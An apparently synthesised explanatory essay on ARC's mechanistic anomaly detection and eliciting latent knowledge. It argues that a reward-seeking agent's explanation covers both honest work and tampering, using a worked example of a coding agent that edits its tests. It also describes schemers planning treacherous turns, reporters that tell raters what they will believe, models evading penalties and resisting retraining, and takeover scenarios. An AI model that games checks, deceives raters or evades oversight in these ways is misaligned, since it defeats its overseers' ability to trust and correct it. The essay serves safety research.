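# When the Simplest Explanation of an AI's Good Behaviour Also Explains Its Harmful Behaviour

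## What does it mean to check an AI by explaining its good behaviour?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way of supervising an AI system whose work people cannot fully inspect. The supervisors first work out why the system behaves well on cases they trust. When it later produces another good-looking result, they check whether the same reason explains it, and treat the result as suspect if not. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, proposed the method, as *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recounts. No complete version exists for large models.

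Developers need such a check because they can rarely train a neural network by scoring it on what they want. Instead, they score it on something they can compute, such as whether code passes its tests, what a sensor reads or how a human rater grades an answer. This score is the measured reward. What the developers hoped it would stand for, such as code that works, is the intended outcome. The two usually agree, but when they differ, training rewards only behaviour that raises the measured reward.

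### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses a running example of a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a machine-learning system that predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. That system is an outcome predictor, which means it predicts what the sensors will register given a situation and a plan of action. A separate part of the AI system, called the policy, chooses the plan of action.

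Suppose the policy uses the predictor to find plans after which the diamond still appears on camera. The measured reward is then the diamond's appearance on camera, and the intended outcome is that the diamond is actually there. A plan that locks the door against a robber scores well, but so does a plan that lets the robber in and puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The second plan is tampering, which means raising the measured reward by changing the measurement.

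The predictor presumably contains information that distinguishes these two plans, since it could hardly predict the footage of a heist without tracking the heist itself. ARC calls the problem of extracting this information eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. One approach is to train a second network, a "reporter", to read the predictor's internal state and output whether the diamond is there, with people supplying the correct answers during training. But people can label only the cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that gives the diamond's true location and one that works out what a person would conclude from the footage are both right. They disagree only where the footage would fool a person. ARC prefers to address this by examining the reasons behind the predictions.

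### From clean cases to an alarm

The procedure starts with a set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. In these situations, the predictor produces a specific pattern in which millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, the views from different cameras agree, and the diamond's position and shape hardly change from one moment to the next.

The next step is to explain that pattern, and ARC distinguishes two kinds of explanation. The teleological explanation is that the predictor shows a steady diamond because its developers trained it to match reality, and in reality diamonds tend to stay put. This is true, but it doesn't help catch tampering, because it also explains the prediction when there is a photograph in front of the lens. The cameras really would show a diamond, and the developers trained the predictor to predict what cameras show. A mechanistic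 explanation accounts for why these particular weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) produce this pattern on this distribution of inputs. It leaves out the training history, which ARC considers no loss because training can affect behaviour only through the weights.

The content of such an explanation depends on the network. A crude predictor might hold something like a list of objects, with a built-in rule that objects persist. A more detailed one might simulate physics, and then the steady picture follows from light bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms.

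When the predictor again forecasts a diamond on camera in a new case, the supervisors apply the coverage test, checking whether the explanation from the clean cases also accounts for this forecast. ARC gives the example of a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, leaving the picture unchanged. The explanation relied on a stable arrangement of atoms, but here the arrangement was not stable, and the picture stayed the same because the robber had copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation doesn't cover the case, so the supervisors flag it. A hacked camera fails the test for a similar reason, since the light it records no longer comes from the diamond. ARC thinks that even a replica correct to the last atom would fail. Atoms normally stay where they are because they withstand small disturbances, whereas here someone engineered a huge disturbance to leave everything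 as it was.

More formally, let f be a function that takes an input and returns a number, such as how safe the diamond looks in the network's prediction. Over the training distribution, which is the range of situations the clean cases come from, f varies around an average E[f]. For a new input x′, the supervisors want to know how much of the deviation f(x′) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms behind the variation in the clean cases and how much from something new. Coverage is therefore a matter of degree, and ARC's stricter versions of the test depend on splitting the explanation into sub-explanations.

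### Odd inputs and odd handling

Engineers have long used a simpler kind of anomaly detection. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu gave the example of a factory whose managers may be unable to define a bad widget but can measure every widget and hold back those several standard deviations from the average.

Anomaly detection would work badly if applied to an AI system's inputs and outputs. Tampering is hard to detect because the outputs that matter most look fine. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes on the problem, points out that many inputs after deployment will differ somewhat from those in training, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would go off constantly. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) instead looks at how the network handles an input. In Xu's example of harmless novelty, a network that learned to add receives larger numbers than any in training.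 If it adds them by the same algorithm, there is no anomaly. *MAD Agenda* describes the reverse case, in which a network has a hidden branch triggered by one particular roll of a billion-sided die, even though that roll is as ordinary as any other.

A language model can produce the same text through different mechanisms. In one of ARC's examples, a character in a story screams, either because the network represents the character as scared or because it represents the character as excited. In another, a character gets a factual question wrong, either because the network lacks the answer or because the character would not know it. A detector built only on frightened screams ought to flag an excited one, even though it is harmless. The test detects a difference in mechanism but does not show whether that difference matters.

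Alarms about harmless cases should be rare as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the clean ones. Xu argues that if a mechanism never appeared in a million clean cases, it can appear in only about one new case in a million, so it is practical for the supervisors to flag everything new. This bound no longer holds for cases outside that distribution.

### What would count as an explanation

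All of this depends on a notion of explanation that nobody has yet fully worked out, as ARC said when it proposed the idea in 2022. Mathematical proof is too strict a standard, since no one expects to prove, from the weights of a network that simulates physics, that the diamonds in its simulation persist. ARC proposes using heuristic arguments instead. A heuristic argument is a chain of reasonable but unproven assumptions that leads to a numerical estimate, and researchers revise it when someone points out structure it left out. The most common assumption is that two quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

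*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's view of the Alignment Research Center's programme, gives a worked example. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, a little over a billion of them, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Someone relying on sampling might check 1,000 numbers at random, find 520 even and 480 odd, and estimate 40/1,000, or 0.04. That estimate assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. Someone making a heuristic argument would instead presume that the scores split evenly and that one number's score carries no information about another's. Their estimate would be zero before they checked anything, and checking the 1,000 numbers would change it only by 40 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Nobody has proved the independence assumption. If it is false,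 ARC is betting that there is a reason why, and that adding this reason to the argument would repair the estimate.

A network that behaves well in every test may still contain a branch that no test triggered, and a thousand more good results would be little evidence against this. Mechanistic analysis matters for safety because it never assumes that unseen behaviour is like behaviour already seen. That is how ARC uses the word "mechanistic", though it concedes in the post that it has no clear definition. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, has developed a different candidate called causal scrubbing. Its users name the few causal connections in a network that they believe matter, scramble the rest, and see how much of the performance remains. ARC thought that causal scrubbing could play the same role in the plan and would run into similar difficulties.

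The explanation does not have to be one a person can understand. In a discussion under his *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano wrote that a good explanation of a chess network would give its winning rate with less computation than playing out games, but would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a human. This separates ARC's aim from most mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to describe a network's internal workings in terms people can follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of that field, treats it as an open question what mechanistic understanding is, and whether to expect a single correct description when several account for the same behaviour. This ambiguity would matter for the coverage test, because two explanations could fit the clean cases equally well but differ on the new one.

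### Where ARC's work stands

In 2022 ARC devoted about a third of its research to defining explanations and another third to using them to detect anomalies. The remaining problem was finding explanations in real networks, and ARC conceded that there was a good chance no method could do this.

The work has since narrowed. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a change of direction in 2025 towards one concrete goal, beating random sampling at understanding what a network outputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reaches that goal for wide multilayer perceptrons, among the simplest neural networks, before any training. This is real progress on estimation, but an untrained network contains none of the learned structure that a safety check would have to explain. Christiano wrote in *Returning to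 ARC* that, for trained networks, ARC cannot yet give the exhaustive account it wants "even for the simplest networks". He would regard it as a huge milestone to explain the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, one of which has 432 parameters.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) has become a lower priority for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists five ingredients of ARC's plan and marks only this one as optional. If it worked, the post argues, it would solve both deceptive alignment (good behaviour in training that conceals other goals) and reward hacking. But nobody has stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher who wrote the post admits that "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work". Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the work aside while it tries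 to understand why models score well in training at all. The post gives his own views and not ARC's, though it was still the newest on ARC's blog on 12 November 2026.

Christiano's return as executive director in 2026 has not obviously changed that order. *Returning to ARC* emphasises finding explanations and using them to forecast how a model will behave in new conditions. He still believes that explanations could help developers train for the causes of what they observe, such as a diamond that is really there, but writes that ARC has spent little time on this lately because the bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all. He thinks this is less likely than not to be tractable, and gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its labour obsolete. If the approach is a bad one, he sees a significant probability of finding out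 within 6 to 12 months. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he was still head of ARC in November 2026 and thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

### The assumption underneath

Even if someone filled all these gaps and supervisors had a correct explanation of a model's good behaviour on the clean cases, the coverage test would catch harm only if harmful behaviour needed something that this explanation lacks. Filan described this assumption to Xu as roughly that a bad thing happens if and only if the AI uses an anomalous mechanism, and Xu accepted the description. *MAD Agenda* states a version of it as the conjecture that simple explanations do not explain bad behaviour, and suggests that much of the approach rests on it.

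This approach is attractive because one test would cover two dangers that researchers usually treat separately, tampering and scheming. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as a means to a long-term goal of its own. ARC imagines a video predictor whose goal is to increase the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately in training because its survival depends on that, but once deployed, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network are active in both cases, but ARC hoped that the mechanism would still differ. In training, the answers vary because the network's beliefs about the world vary, while the decision to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas in the rebellion the answers vary with strategy. If the test raised an alarm at that point, the developers could shut the system down and retrain it on that case, unless even a temporary shutdown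 would cause a catastrophe.

Filan raised a harder case with Xu, in which an AI plans from the outset to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and checks the date every day. He asked what would be anomalous on day 50, since the AI runs the same plan and the same check as before. Xu answered that it depends on what the explanation has to include. If training ended on day 40, any argument for why the system never did harm must include the step that the date check always gave the same result. That step is false on day 50, so the supervisors can flag an anomaly without knowing what the AI is about to do.

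That answer works because the plan depends on something that stayed constant throughout training and then changed. It is less reassuring if a single unchanged rule, such as doing whatever scores best, leads to honest work during training and to tampering later. This possibility is hard to dismiss when developers currently train their agents "to get as much reward as they can" (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

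## How can one simple objective explain both good and harmful behaviour?

Consider a model that follows the same rule throughout training and deployment, which is to take whichever action it expects to score best. In symbols, its policy is

a*(s) = argmax over a of E[R | s, a]

Here s is the situation, a is any action available in it, R is the measured reward, and E[R | s, a] is the average reward the model expects from taking a in s. The argmax is the action with the highest expected reward. A model that chooses its actions this way is a reward-seeker.

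Let U be the intended outcome. The developers want a model that takes the action with the highest E[U | s, a], but they can only compute R. If the same action maximises both R and U in every training situation, even if their values differ, the reward-seeker and the model the developers want behave identically and earn identical scores, so the scores give no basis for choosing between them. If a later situation offers an action that ranks highest on R but low on U, the reward-seeker takes it, by the same rule it followed in training.

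### A coding agent that can edit its tests

Suppose a coding agent receives a bug to fix and scores 1 if a set of tests passes and 0 otherwise (the numbers in this example are invented). During training, the test files are read-only. An honest fix passes with probability 0.9, a partial fix with probability 0.5, and giving up never passes. After deployment, the agent can change the test files, and if it rewrites them, they pass with probability 0.99. For simplicity, suppose also that code passes the original tests only if it works.

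| Action | Expected score in training | Expected score once the agent can edit the tests | Chance that the code works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Partial fix | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit the tests | not available | 0.99 | 0 |

In training, fixing the bug has both the highest expected score and the best chance of producing working code. Later, editing the tests has the highest expected score but leaves the bug in place. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected score in both settings, so explaining its behaviour doesn't require a second rule or a change of goal.

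*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's method, frames the coverage test in terms of reward. The model scores well on a new input, and the supervisors want to know whether it does so for anomalous reasons. Suppose the agent expects a score of 0.9 from the action it picks in training and 0.99 in the new case. The supervisors then have a deviation of 0.09 to explain. If they apply the test to the policy, the training explanation accounts for the whole deviation, because the agent is still picking the action with the highest expected score, from a list that now has one more action.

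The test's leniency here is hard to fault, because its users want the same leniency elsewhere. For example, Xu's adding network should not set off an alarm when it receives larger numbers. The coding agent has likewise encountered a larger number than before, and it compares that number with the others as it always did.

The rule also predicts that the agent will often work honestly after deployment. On an easy bug, where an honest fix passes with probability 0.995, the agent leaves the tests alone even though it could edit them. It tampers only when tampering scores better, which in this example happens on the harder bugs. Weeks of good behaviour with editable tests would therefore not show that the agent cares whether the code works.

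Penalties change how much reward each action earns, but not the model's rule for choosing between actions. Suppose the developers add an inspection that catches tampering with probability d and subtracts one point when it does. Editing the tests is then worth 0.99 − d, which is still more than the honest fix is worth whenever d is below 0.09. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano warns that penalising bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward but "simply try harder to avoid being penalized". He adds that if developers respond to tampering by reasserting control and retraining the model, a penalty-avoiding model has an incentive to stop them from noticing or from regaining control.

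Christiano sees no conceptual break between a model that seeks reward by trying to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one that would try to take over the US government. He thinks a takeover attempt would only require a smarter model doing something similar. If he is right, the explanation for good behaviour in training could apply to a takeover attempt as fully as it applies to editing a test file. But he also says it isn't clear that scaling up current training would make models seek reward robustly.

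### Is "whatever scores best" a real explanation?

One might object that this explanation is teleological, because it gives the behaviour's purpose but not how the weights produce it. ARC set teleological explanations aside because they also cover tampering. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, gives the example of an AI that guards a vault and designs another AI or hires people to help. Supervisors who know only that the helpers pursue the goal they were given can't tell whether the helpers achieve it by legitimate means. Christiano agreed in a comment.

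For a true reward-seeker, however, the rule describes the computation itself. One part of the network estimates the score of each candidate action, another compares the estimates, and the network takes the action with the highest one. The rule is therefore a mechanistic explanation, even though it is short and mentions scores.

The clearest case is a system whose developers built it to work this way. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, call their version of the diamond vault the SmartVault. A predictor forecasts the footage each plan would produce, a model trained on human judgements rates that footage, and the system carries out the plan with the highest rating. Because the developers designed the system to choose this way, the explanation doesn't depend on a neural network having acquired a desire for reward. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently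 distinguish different mechanisms?* treats the risk of choosing actions for outcomes that only look good as the same whether the predictive model is part of an explicit planning algorithm or of a learned policy.

The explanations ARC has in mind would be far longer than one sentence. In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano wrote in 2026 that he hopes for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters for a trillion-parameter network. An explanation that detailed might record that the test files were always read-only, a fact that a stricter test could use. The counterexample shows that the plain version of the test fails, in which the supervisors accept a new case whenever the training explanation fits it.

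Soon after the Alignment Research Center published the idea, Ramana Kumar raised a similar worry in the comments on its post. He objected that an explanation might account for the predictions both in training and in a new case even though the diamond was safe only in training. For instance, a predictor's notion of object permanence might match the human one on every training input but differ from it on a new one. Christiano asked for a concrete case, said he could not construct one, and tentatively concluded that it can't happen. They were discussing the outcome predictor, but it is easy to give a concrete case for the policy, such as the coding agent.

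Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, found "something fishy" in the post's move from a diamond staying put for the usual reasons to an AI making a decision for the usual reasons. Christiano replied that in the diamond example the system picks actions by search, and the test concerns why the diamond is predicted to appear safe. So ARC's plan for catching tampering did not depend on explaining the policy, and the counterexample does not undermine it.

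Xu described a broader hope to Filan (2023), that in both tampering and deceptive alignment, the mechanism by which the AI selects actions might be "no longer the same mechanism that it was using during the training distribution". That would be true of many failures, but not of a reward-seeker, which uses the same mechanism to select the honest fix and the edited tests.

### An agent with a trigger

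By contrast, a coding agent might work honestly until it sees a trigger, such as a particular date, and then sabotage the code. As in the day-50 case, the explanation for its good behaviour in training includes the fact that the trigger never appeared, so it no longer holds when the agent does harm.

Christiano gave a sharper version of this in reply to Vikrant Varma, who had suggested that deceptive reasoning might itself be part of the training explanation. Suppose a model deliberates on every input about whether to tell the truth or carry out a treacherous turn (a sudden betrayal after a period of good behaviour). In training it always decides to tell the truth, so the supervisors can replace the deliberation with the constant answer "tell the truth" and still explain everything the model did in training. When the model later decides to lie, this simplified explanation no longer accounts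 for its output, and the supervisors flag it.

The same substitution in the coding agent would replace its comparison of scores with the constant answer "honest fix". This would work if the agent had only the three training actions in the table, but a real agent chooses among a huge number of possible patches, and the best one differs from bug to bug. On one bug, a small patch might pass with probability 0.7 and a full rewrite with probability 0.4, and on the next bug these might be reversed. The explanation needs the comparison to account for which patch the agent chose, and with the comparison it also accounts for editing the tests. The triggered agent's date check is different because it never affects anything in training.

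A schemer can also look like it follows one rule, since it always does what best serves its long-term goal. In training, the best way to serve that goal is to score well, so the supervisors can explain every choice by the score alone. But unlike a reward-seeker, a schemer has a goal beyond the score, and the explanation fails when the schemer later gives up score for that goal.

All this assumes that supervisors can describe the mechanism at the right level of detail, which Filan questioned in his discussion with Xu. If the description is general enough, a person who takes up chess after other board games is still reasoning in the same way. Filan observed that such a general description would also fit an AI that has always been waiting until it can take over. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection" and restated it with the example of a meteor heading for Earth. People would want their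 AI to improvise something drastic to deflect the meteor, but not to notice that everyone is distracted and start a rebellion. Filan wasn't sure what notion of a reasoning mechanism would distinguish the two.

A triggered agent or a schemer therefore escapes only if the supervisors describe it too generally. But an accurate description of how a reward-seeker chooses is already general enough to cover its harmful behaviour.

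### Answers that raters will believe

The measured reward is often a person's approval. Suppose R is whether a human rater accepts an assistant's answer, U is whether the answer is true, and the assistant says whatever raters will believe. When raters can check the answer, they believe it only if it is true, so the assistant tells the truth. When they can't check, it gives the most believable answer, true or not.

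Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains how training could lead to this. A developer wants a language model to stop repeating superstitions, so she marks a list of answers right or wrong. When the question is what happens if someone breaks a mirror, she marks "nothing" right and "seven years of bad luck" wrong. A model could fit her marks by telling the truth or by saying what she thinks is true. Both rules fit equally well if all her marks are correct, but only the second fits them all if she has marked even one answer incorrectly.

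In the essay's hypothetical, she asks the trained model for a superintelligent insight. The model replies that all problems are caused by her outgroup (people unlike her and her friends), and she is delighted. The objective of saying what this person will believe explains that reply as well as it explains the correct answer about the mirror.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues worked out the technical form of this problem for the reporter that answers questions about the diamond. For simplicity, they assumed that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which. Someone who knows a few of the variables can use it to infer probabilities for the rest.

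The reporter they want is the direct translator, which converts what the predictor has inferred into the variables that people use. Suppose the human net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's net records what is at each point in space. The direct translator looks through the points, finds the diamond and reports which of the human descriptions fits. It reports that the diamond is gone whenever the predictor's net records it as gone, whatever the footage shows.

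The reporter they fear, the human simulator, ignores most of what the predictor has inferred and uses only the opening footage, the planned actions and the predicted footage that follows. It works out what a person who saw all this would believe and reports that, whereas the direct translator reports what the person should believe.

Both reporters have the same loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) on cases that people can label, such as those in which a weak AI operates the vault. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and has a lower loss than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues write that simulating a human is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", because a human produced them.

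Better labels delay R and U from diverging but don't prevent it. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a skilled person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels herself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator and an observer each think of a few, and the operator exploits one that the observer missed, so the observer sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives wrong answers in training, and training corrects it. But a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses, passes training and still fails on an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

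It is unclear which reporter training would find. Christiano and colleagues initially thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter only has to translate it. A preference for simple solutions might also help, since simulating a person's reasoning seems complicated. However, Astral Codex Ten reports a worry from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that if the predictor tracks the diamond atom by atom, translation could be more complicated than simulating a person. ARC's *ELK prize results* also considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster. These are constructed worst cases, and they do not show how often a real network would simulate its raters.

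If training finds a human simulator, a coverage test applied to the reporter would miss its false answers. The reporter answers correctly because it infers what a person would conclude from the footage, and the same explanation covers its report that the diamond is safe after a robber has taped a photograph over the lens. Using this reporter to choose plans would make things worse, because the search would again favour plans that fool people.

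### When the counterexample applies

The argument works only if one mechanism drives both the good behaviour and the harm. Some coding agents might never estimate a score and instead rely on many habits, such as reading the error message first and changing as little code as possible. None of those habits leads to rewriting the tests, so if such an agent did rewrite them, it would be using a new mechanism, which the coverage test could detect.

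That mechanism may work the same way in training and in the harmful case, with only its inputs changing. The coding agent learns about its ability to edit the test files in the same way it learns anything else about its surroundings, and the mechanism that estimated 0.9 for the honest fix also estimates 0.99 for the edit. If tampering instead required a skill the agent had never used in training, such as forging a colleague's approval, the agent would still compare scores as before, but the supervisors might notice the new skill in how it built the plan. Honest work can also require new skills, so the appearance of one would be weaker evidence of harm than it looks.

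Finally, training must never have included a case where R and U differ. The developers could have included some tasks with editable tests, checked by other means whether the code worked, and scored tampering as a failure. An agent that edited tests would then have done badly, and the counterexample would hold only if the improved score also failed to match what the developers wanted in some situation that training did not cover.

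Many models meet this last condition without seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right. "Runs to the right" would still explain its behaviour if someone moved the coin, so a coverage test on its policy would find nothing wrong there either. But the failure would be easy to see because the agent would miss the coin and its score would fall, whereas a reward-seeker's score goes up when it tampers.

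## Do trained models pursue measured reward or approval?

The coding agent that edits its tests passes the coverage test only if it chooses actions by comparing their expected scores. Researchers disagree about whether training produces models that do this. They disagree about both what reward does to a neural network and how to interpret the growing number of cases in which models cheat.

### Why training might produce reward-seekers

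In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks using scores largely from human raters. By the end of training, Alex can do scientific research on its own. Cotra infers that Alex would also know that it is a machine-learning model, how its training works and what mistakes its raters tend to make.

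Some training cases will then reward dishonesty. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score better by keeping quiet. As with the mistaken marks about superstitions, Alex would score best by working out what the raters will reward and doing that, which Cotra calls playing the training game.

Magma could hire more thoughtful raters, or set up temptations and penalise Alex for giving in. Cotra expects such measures to make Alex behave well in every situation the company can test. But a model that works out what now scores well would still have an advantage over an honest one. The honest model could at best match its score, and only if training contained no case in which Alex could realise that dishonesty would score higher. Cotra suspects that Alex would play the training game even then, though she does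 not defend this in the essay.

In her deliberately simple scenario, a company races ahead and takes only basic precautions. She argues that Alex would have reason to seize control whether it wanted reward or something else. Alex's goal does matter for the coverage test, however, because a schemer's eventual betrayal could set off an alarm.

Christiano uses the term training-gaming for pursuing whatever behaviour training is most likely to select. In *Returning to ARC* he calls it very similar to reward-seeking and thinks it could emerge in very capable models however developers set up the details of training. He also writes that evidence from the last few years has made penalty-avoiding reward-seekers look more likely.

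Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) compares schemers with models that seek reward on the current episode, meaning a single attempt at a training task. A schemer must do extra reasoning to work out that scoring well now serves its long-term goal, and to keep checking whether it is time to act. Carlsmith roughly estimates that if working out the plan takes ten steps, in a network that can perform fewer than 10,000 in sequence, the schemer uses about 0.1% of its computation on it. Its goal can be simpler, but he estimates that this saves at most 0.0001% of the network's parameters. On these numbers, training should favour the reward-seeker.

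He doesn't put much weight on the estimate, because ordinary factors, such as when developers stop training, could outweigh either effect. The estimate also compares reward-seekers only with schemers, and leaves open whether a collection of habits would be more likely than either.

### Why reward might only build habits

Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), argued that people who expect reward-seekers misunderstand what reward does. His argument is easiest to follow from the update that a common family of training algorithms, called policy gradients, makes after each attempt at a task. In its simplest form, the update is

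Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. R is the measured reward, b is a baseline such as the usual score, and α sets the step size. If a coding agent usually scores 0.6 and scores 1 for a particular fix, the update makes that fix more likely in similar situations, in proportion to the difference of 0.4.

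Training uses the reward, R, to update the model's weights, but unless the model is a reward-seeker, its computations need not represent R at all. The update strengthens whatever produced the good score, which might be an estimate of the score but might equally be a habit such as reading the error message first.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the training strengthens routines for spotting rubbish and picking it up. Turner asks why the robot would press the button itself if it later understood that the button changes its weights, since nothing in its training strengthened a desire for such changes. If the robot cares about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cares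 about pressing buttons.

Turner disputes the usual reply that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want reward. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced animals whose goal is to pass on their genes, since it selected for doing so, but it did not. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. If an agent scores only when it reaches a target, and the target is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

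Theorems also show that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner objects that the theorems' conditions do not hold outside small artificial problems. If they did, people's learning could force them to cross the world for a drug they had never tried, because it would be rewarding. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner's argument is weaker for the models that developers now train, partly for reasons he raised himself. He noted that training on a wide range of tasks could favour reward-seeking. When an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, maze habits help only in mazes, but thinking about reward can help with both. He also had not yet analysed reinforcement learning (training by reward) that starts from a language model. Such a model has already read about graders, tests and rewards, so early in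 training it may consider what a grader will reward, and the updates can then strengthen that thinking. Turner describes the same process in people, where someone who eats pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be becomes more likely to act for the sake of reward.

His claim is also limited in scope. In a note added in 2023, he says that the essay addresses model-free policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly instead of using a model of the world to plan. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Turner's claim also doesn't cover the SmartVault, which has a built-in search for highly rated plans.

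### A correct description that is not the mechanism

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025 to predict what drives a trained model. It considers "cognitive patterns" inside a network and asks which of them act during training in ways that cause training to keep them. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three main candidates:

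- Fitness-seekers aim to have influence in deployment, or at something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want influence in deployment as a means to long-term power.
- Kludges pursue a patchwork of things that went along with being selected, such as hard-coding the answers that tests expect and flattering the user.

At their best, these models all behave identically in training, including cheating when cheating scores well. "Does whatever scores best" therefore correctly describes how each behaves in training, but that does not mean each has a mechanism for finding what scores best.

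A model could have 10,000 separate routines, one for each kind of training task, each tuned until it scores as highly as possible. An observer could predict everything the model does in training with a one-sentence rule, that it does whatever would score best, even though no part of the network estimates a score. If the model then met a task where editing the tests would raise its score, the observer would wrongly predict that it edits them, because none of its routines does that. An explanation based on the weights would list the routines, so it would not predict test editing.

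A goal that takes one short sentence to state in English can require a large mechanism in a network, so training may not favour that goal even if it prefers networks with shorter descriptions. Carlsmith also thinks that a simpler goal saves little once a model already represents ideas such as "what humans would approve of". He raises a consideration against simpler goals too, using the example of two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one for the pay at the end and the other because he loves stacking bricks. Carlsmith would bet on the second man, whose many small tastes about bricks might serve him better than reasoning from a distant payoff. He applies this argument to schemers and gives it little weight. It would also count somewhat against a reward-seeker that had to work out afresh what each grader wanted.

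An acknowledged gap in the behavioural selection model is that it leaves out how an AI's own reflection affects what it pursues. The follow-up suggests that reflection might be the dominant influence. An AI's motives could also change after deployment as it gains memory and learns from other AIs.

### Telling the motives apart

A model might also cheat because it is obsessed with completing its task, as it understands the task, and treats rules and side effects as obstacles. Changing the situation in the right way should distinguish this motive from reward-seeking and habit.

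| Change | Reward-seeker | Model with learned habits | Task-obsessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that the grader rewards something the user does not want | Follows the grader | Carries on as before | Does what the user asked |
| It finds a way to cheat unlike any in training | Uses it if it scores better | Probably does not use it | Uses it if it completes the task |
| It learns that a familiar trick no longer scores | Drops it | Keeps trying it | Drops it unless it helps complete the task |

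Real models may have a mixture of motives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree that depends on the kind of input. A model might rely on habits of pleasing people in ordinary conversation but think about graders during coding tasks that resemble its training. Task obsession is also hard to distinguish from reward-seeking when the instruction is to make the tests pass.

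### What cheating alone can show

Much of the published evidence comes from experiments that measure how often models cheat but don't vary what the models believe about the score. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) concerns science questions that a model can answer correctly by guessing and checking instead of deriving the answer. The paper's explanation for the guessing is that developers often train only on whether the final answer is correct. A guess that succeeds one time in fifty then earns an average reward of 0.02, while giving up earns nothing. Training also reinforces a successful guess as much as a successful derivation.

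That explanation is a conjecture, and the paper describes a controlled training experiment as the natural way to test it. Even if the explanation is right, it describes what the training rewards, not what the model pursues. A model that guesses out of habit when stuck would give the same answers as one that guesses because it has worked out that guessing earns more reward.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) bears more directly on habits. The researchers gave frontier coding models difficult, unseen problems in an environment hardened against cheating. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching the project's history or the rest of the machine for the finished fix. The researchers interpret this as a shortcut the models learned in training environments that leaked answers and still try when no answers are leaked.

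This is some evidence for learned habits, but a reward-seeker might do the same, since it could not predict that the search would fail, and searching is most useful when an honest attempt is likely to fail. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, as with the coding agent that edits its tests only for difficult bugs. A better test would convince the models that a found answer earns no credit, then check whether they keep looking. The study left out OpenAI's GPT models and the Qwen models for technical reasons.

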